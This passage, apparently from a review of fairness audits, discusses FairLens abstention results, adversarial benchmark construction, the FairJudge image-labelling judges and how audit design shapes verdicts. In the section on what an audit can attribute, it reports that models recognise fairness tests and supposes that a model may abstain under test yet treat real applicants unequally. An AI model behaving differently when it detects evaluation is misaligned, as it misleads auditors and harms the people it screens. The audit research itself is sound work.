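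They then used five VLMs, including Gemma-3-27B, to build a fixed benchmark of 55,204 picture-question pairs. GPT-5.5 abstained on 96.5% of the original questions and 91.1% of the new pairs. Gemini 3 Pro's abstention rate fell from 98.9% to 79.0%. A test with only the original questions would have put Gemini 3 Pro slightly ahead of GPT-5.5, but it was 12 points behind on the new benchmark.

Some of the decline may come from a change in what the questions mean. One question first asked whether a person has difficulty learning new technology. After three rewrites, it asked whether a volunteer would expect the person to need more help than others in a technology class. A model that answers yes may be predicting the volunteer's prejudice, much like a model that describes a recruiter's bias in FairLens. Li and colleagues checked 1,500 questions by hand and judged that 95.2% measured harmful bias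 and were best answered by abstaining, but reasonable people could disagree about questions like this one.

The benchmark also counts every yes-or-no answer as bias, regardless of which group the picture shows, so the score measures unsupported claims rather than unequal treatment of groups. The agents keep looking for questions that cause failures, so the rates do not estimate how often a model makes such claims in ordinary use.

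DyMT-ESB applies a similar approach to text conversations. A language model writes each new user message in response to the previous reply, without stating a negative stereotype outright. In some conversations, the first biased reply came after the fifth turn, so a five-turn test would have missed it.

### A judge that can decline to label a picture

Audits of image generators need labels for the people in the pictures. For example, to find out whether a generator mostly draws doctors as men, an auditor has to decide which of the doctors are men. Face classifiers such as DeepFace can label gender, race and age, but not religion or disability, where the evidence may be a piece of clothing or a wheelchair.

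*FairJudge* (Al Sahili, Fetanat and colleagues, 2025) gave this task to GPT-4.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 4. The judge must choose from a fixed list of labels, point to visible evidence and answer "unspecified" if there isn't enough. GPT-4.1 matched FairFace's race labels 88% of the time, compared with 69% for CLIP and 48% for DeepFace. The next table gives accuracy on 469 generated pictures for attributes that DeepFace does not cover.

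| Method | Religion | Culture | Disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 34.5% | 32.2% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.9% | 25.8% | 93.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.7% | 27.1% | 79.5% |
| Llama 4 | 70.0% | 39.7% | 90.2% |

The judges did much better than CLIP on religion, but two of the three did worse on culture. High scores on disability are weak evidence of accuracy, because the published scoring rules count "unspecified" as correct when a picture has no disability label, and 87.2% of the pictures have none. A judge that always answered "unspecified" would score about 87%, which is better than Gemini and only 6 points below GPT-4.1. Accuracy on the 60 pictures that do have a disability label would be more informative.

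It is also unclear how much abstaining helps. In a test on other pictures, Llama 4's accuracy on gender was 45% when it had to choose a label and 99% with the full method. But Al Sahili and colleagues count "unspecified" as an error for gender, so abstaining cannot have raised that score directly. Something else about the prompt or the answer format must have changed the result.

FairJudge requires a model to infer race and religion from appearance, which developers might reasonably discourage in a VLM that deals with the public. The researchers recommend using FairJudge only to study models and datasets, and never to automate decisions about individuals.

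### What an audit can attribute

An audit's design can affect its result as much as the model does. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five language models job applications, loan applications and medical cases that differed only in the person's name. No difference between groups remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Karvonen and Marks had found differences of up to 12 points in hiring, but they used other models and more realistic prompts.

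Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applications that were identical except for the names, and the models gave all four the same rank every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. That fell to 2% when the applications also differed in quality. A FairLens question about whether someone looks more like a criminal or a law-abiding civilian is probably just as easy for a model to recognise as a test. A model that abstains on it might still treat people differently when it screens real applicants.

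The order of options may also affect results. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first gave candidates a small advantage, at least comparable to any effect of race or gender. FairLens keeps its answer options in a fixed order with "Cannot tell" last, so a model that prefers early options would look less sound than it is. Hirota and colleagues showed that the surroundings in a photograph can also change a bias score. Cropping photographs to the face reduces that problem.

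Even a well-designed audit describes models as their developers released them. Soundness was 85.7% for Qwen2.5-VL and 65.8% for the newer Qwen3-VL, but the models differ in many ways, and FairLens cannot show which difference caused the decline. It also does not compare any model with a debiased version, so it provides no evidence for or against adversarial training. To measure a training method's effect, researchers have to train otherwise similar models with and without it, as Tan and colleagues did with image classifiers, and then run the same audit on each.

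Khazaie and colleagues have released the questions and the list of photographs, so other researchers could do this with FairLens. But the release does not include the models' replies, so anyone checking the published bias rates with a different judge would first have to generate new ones.
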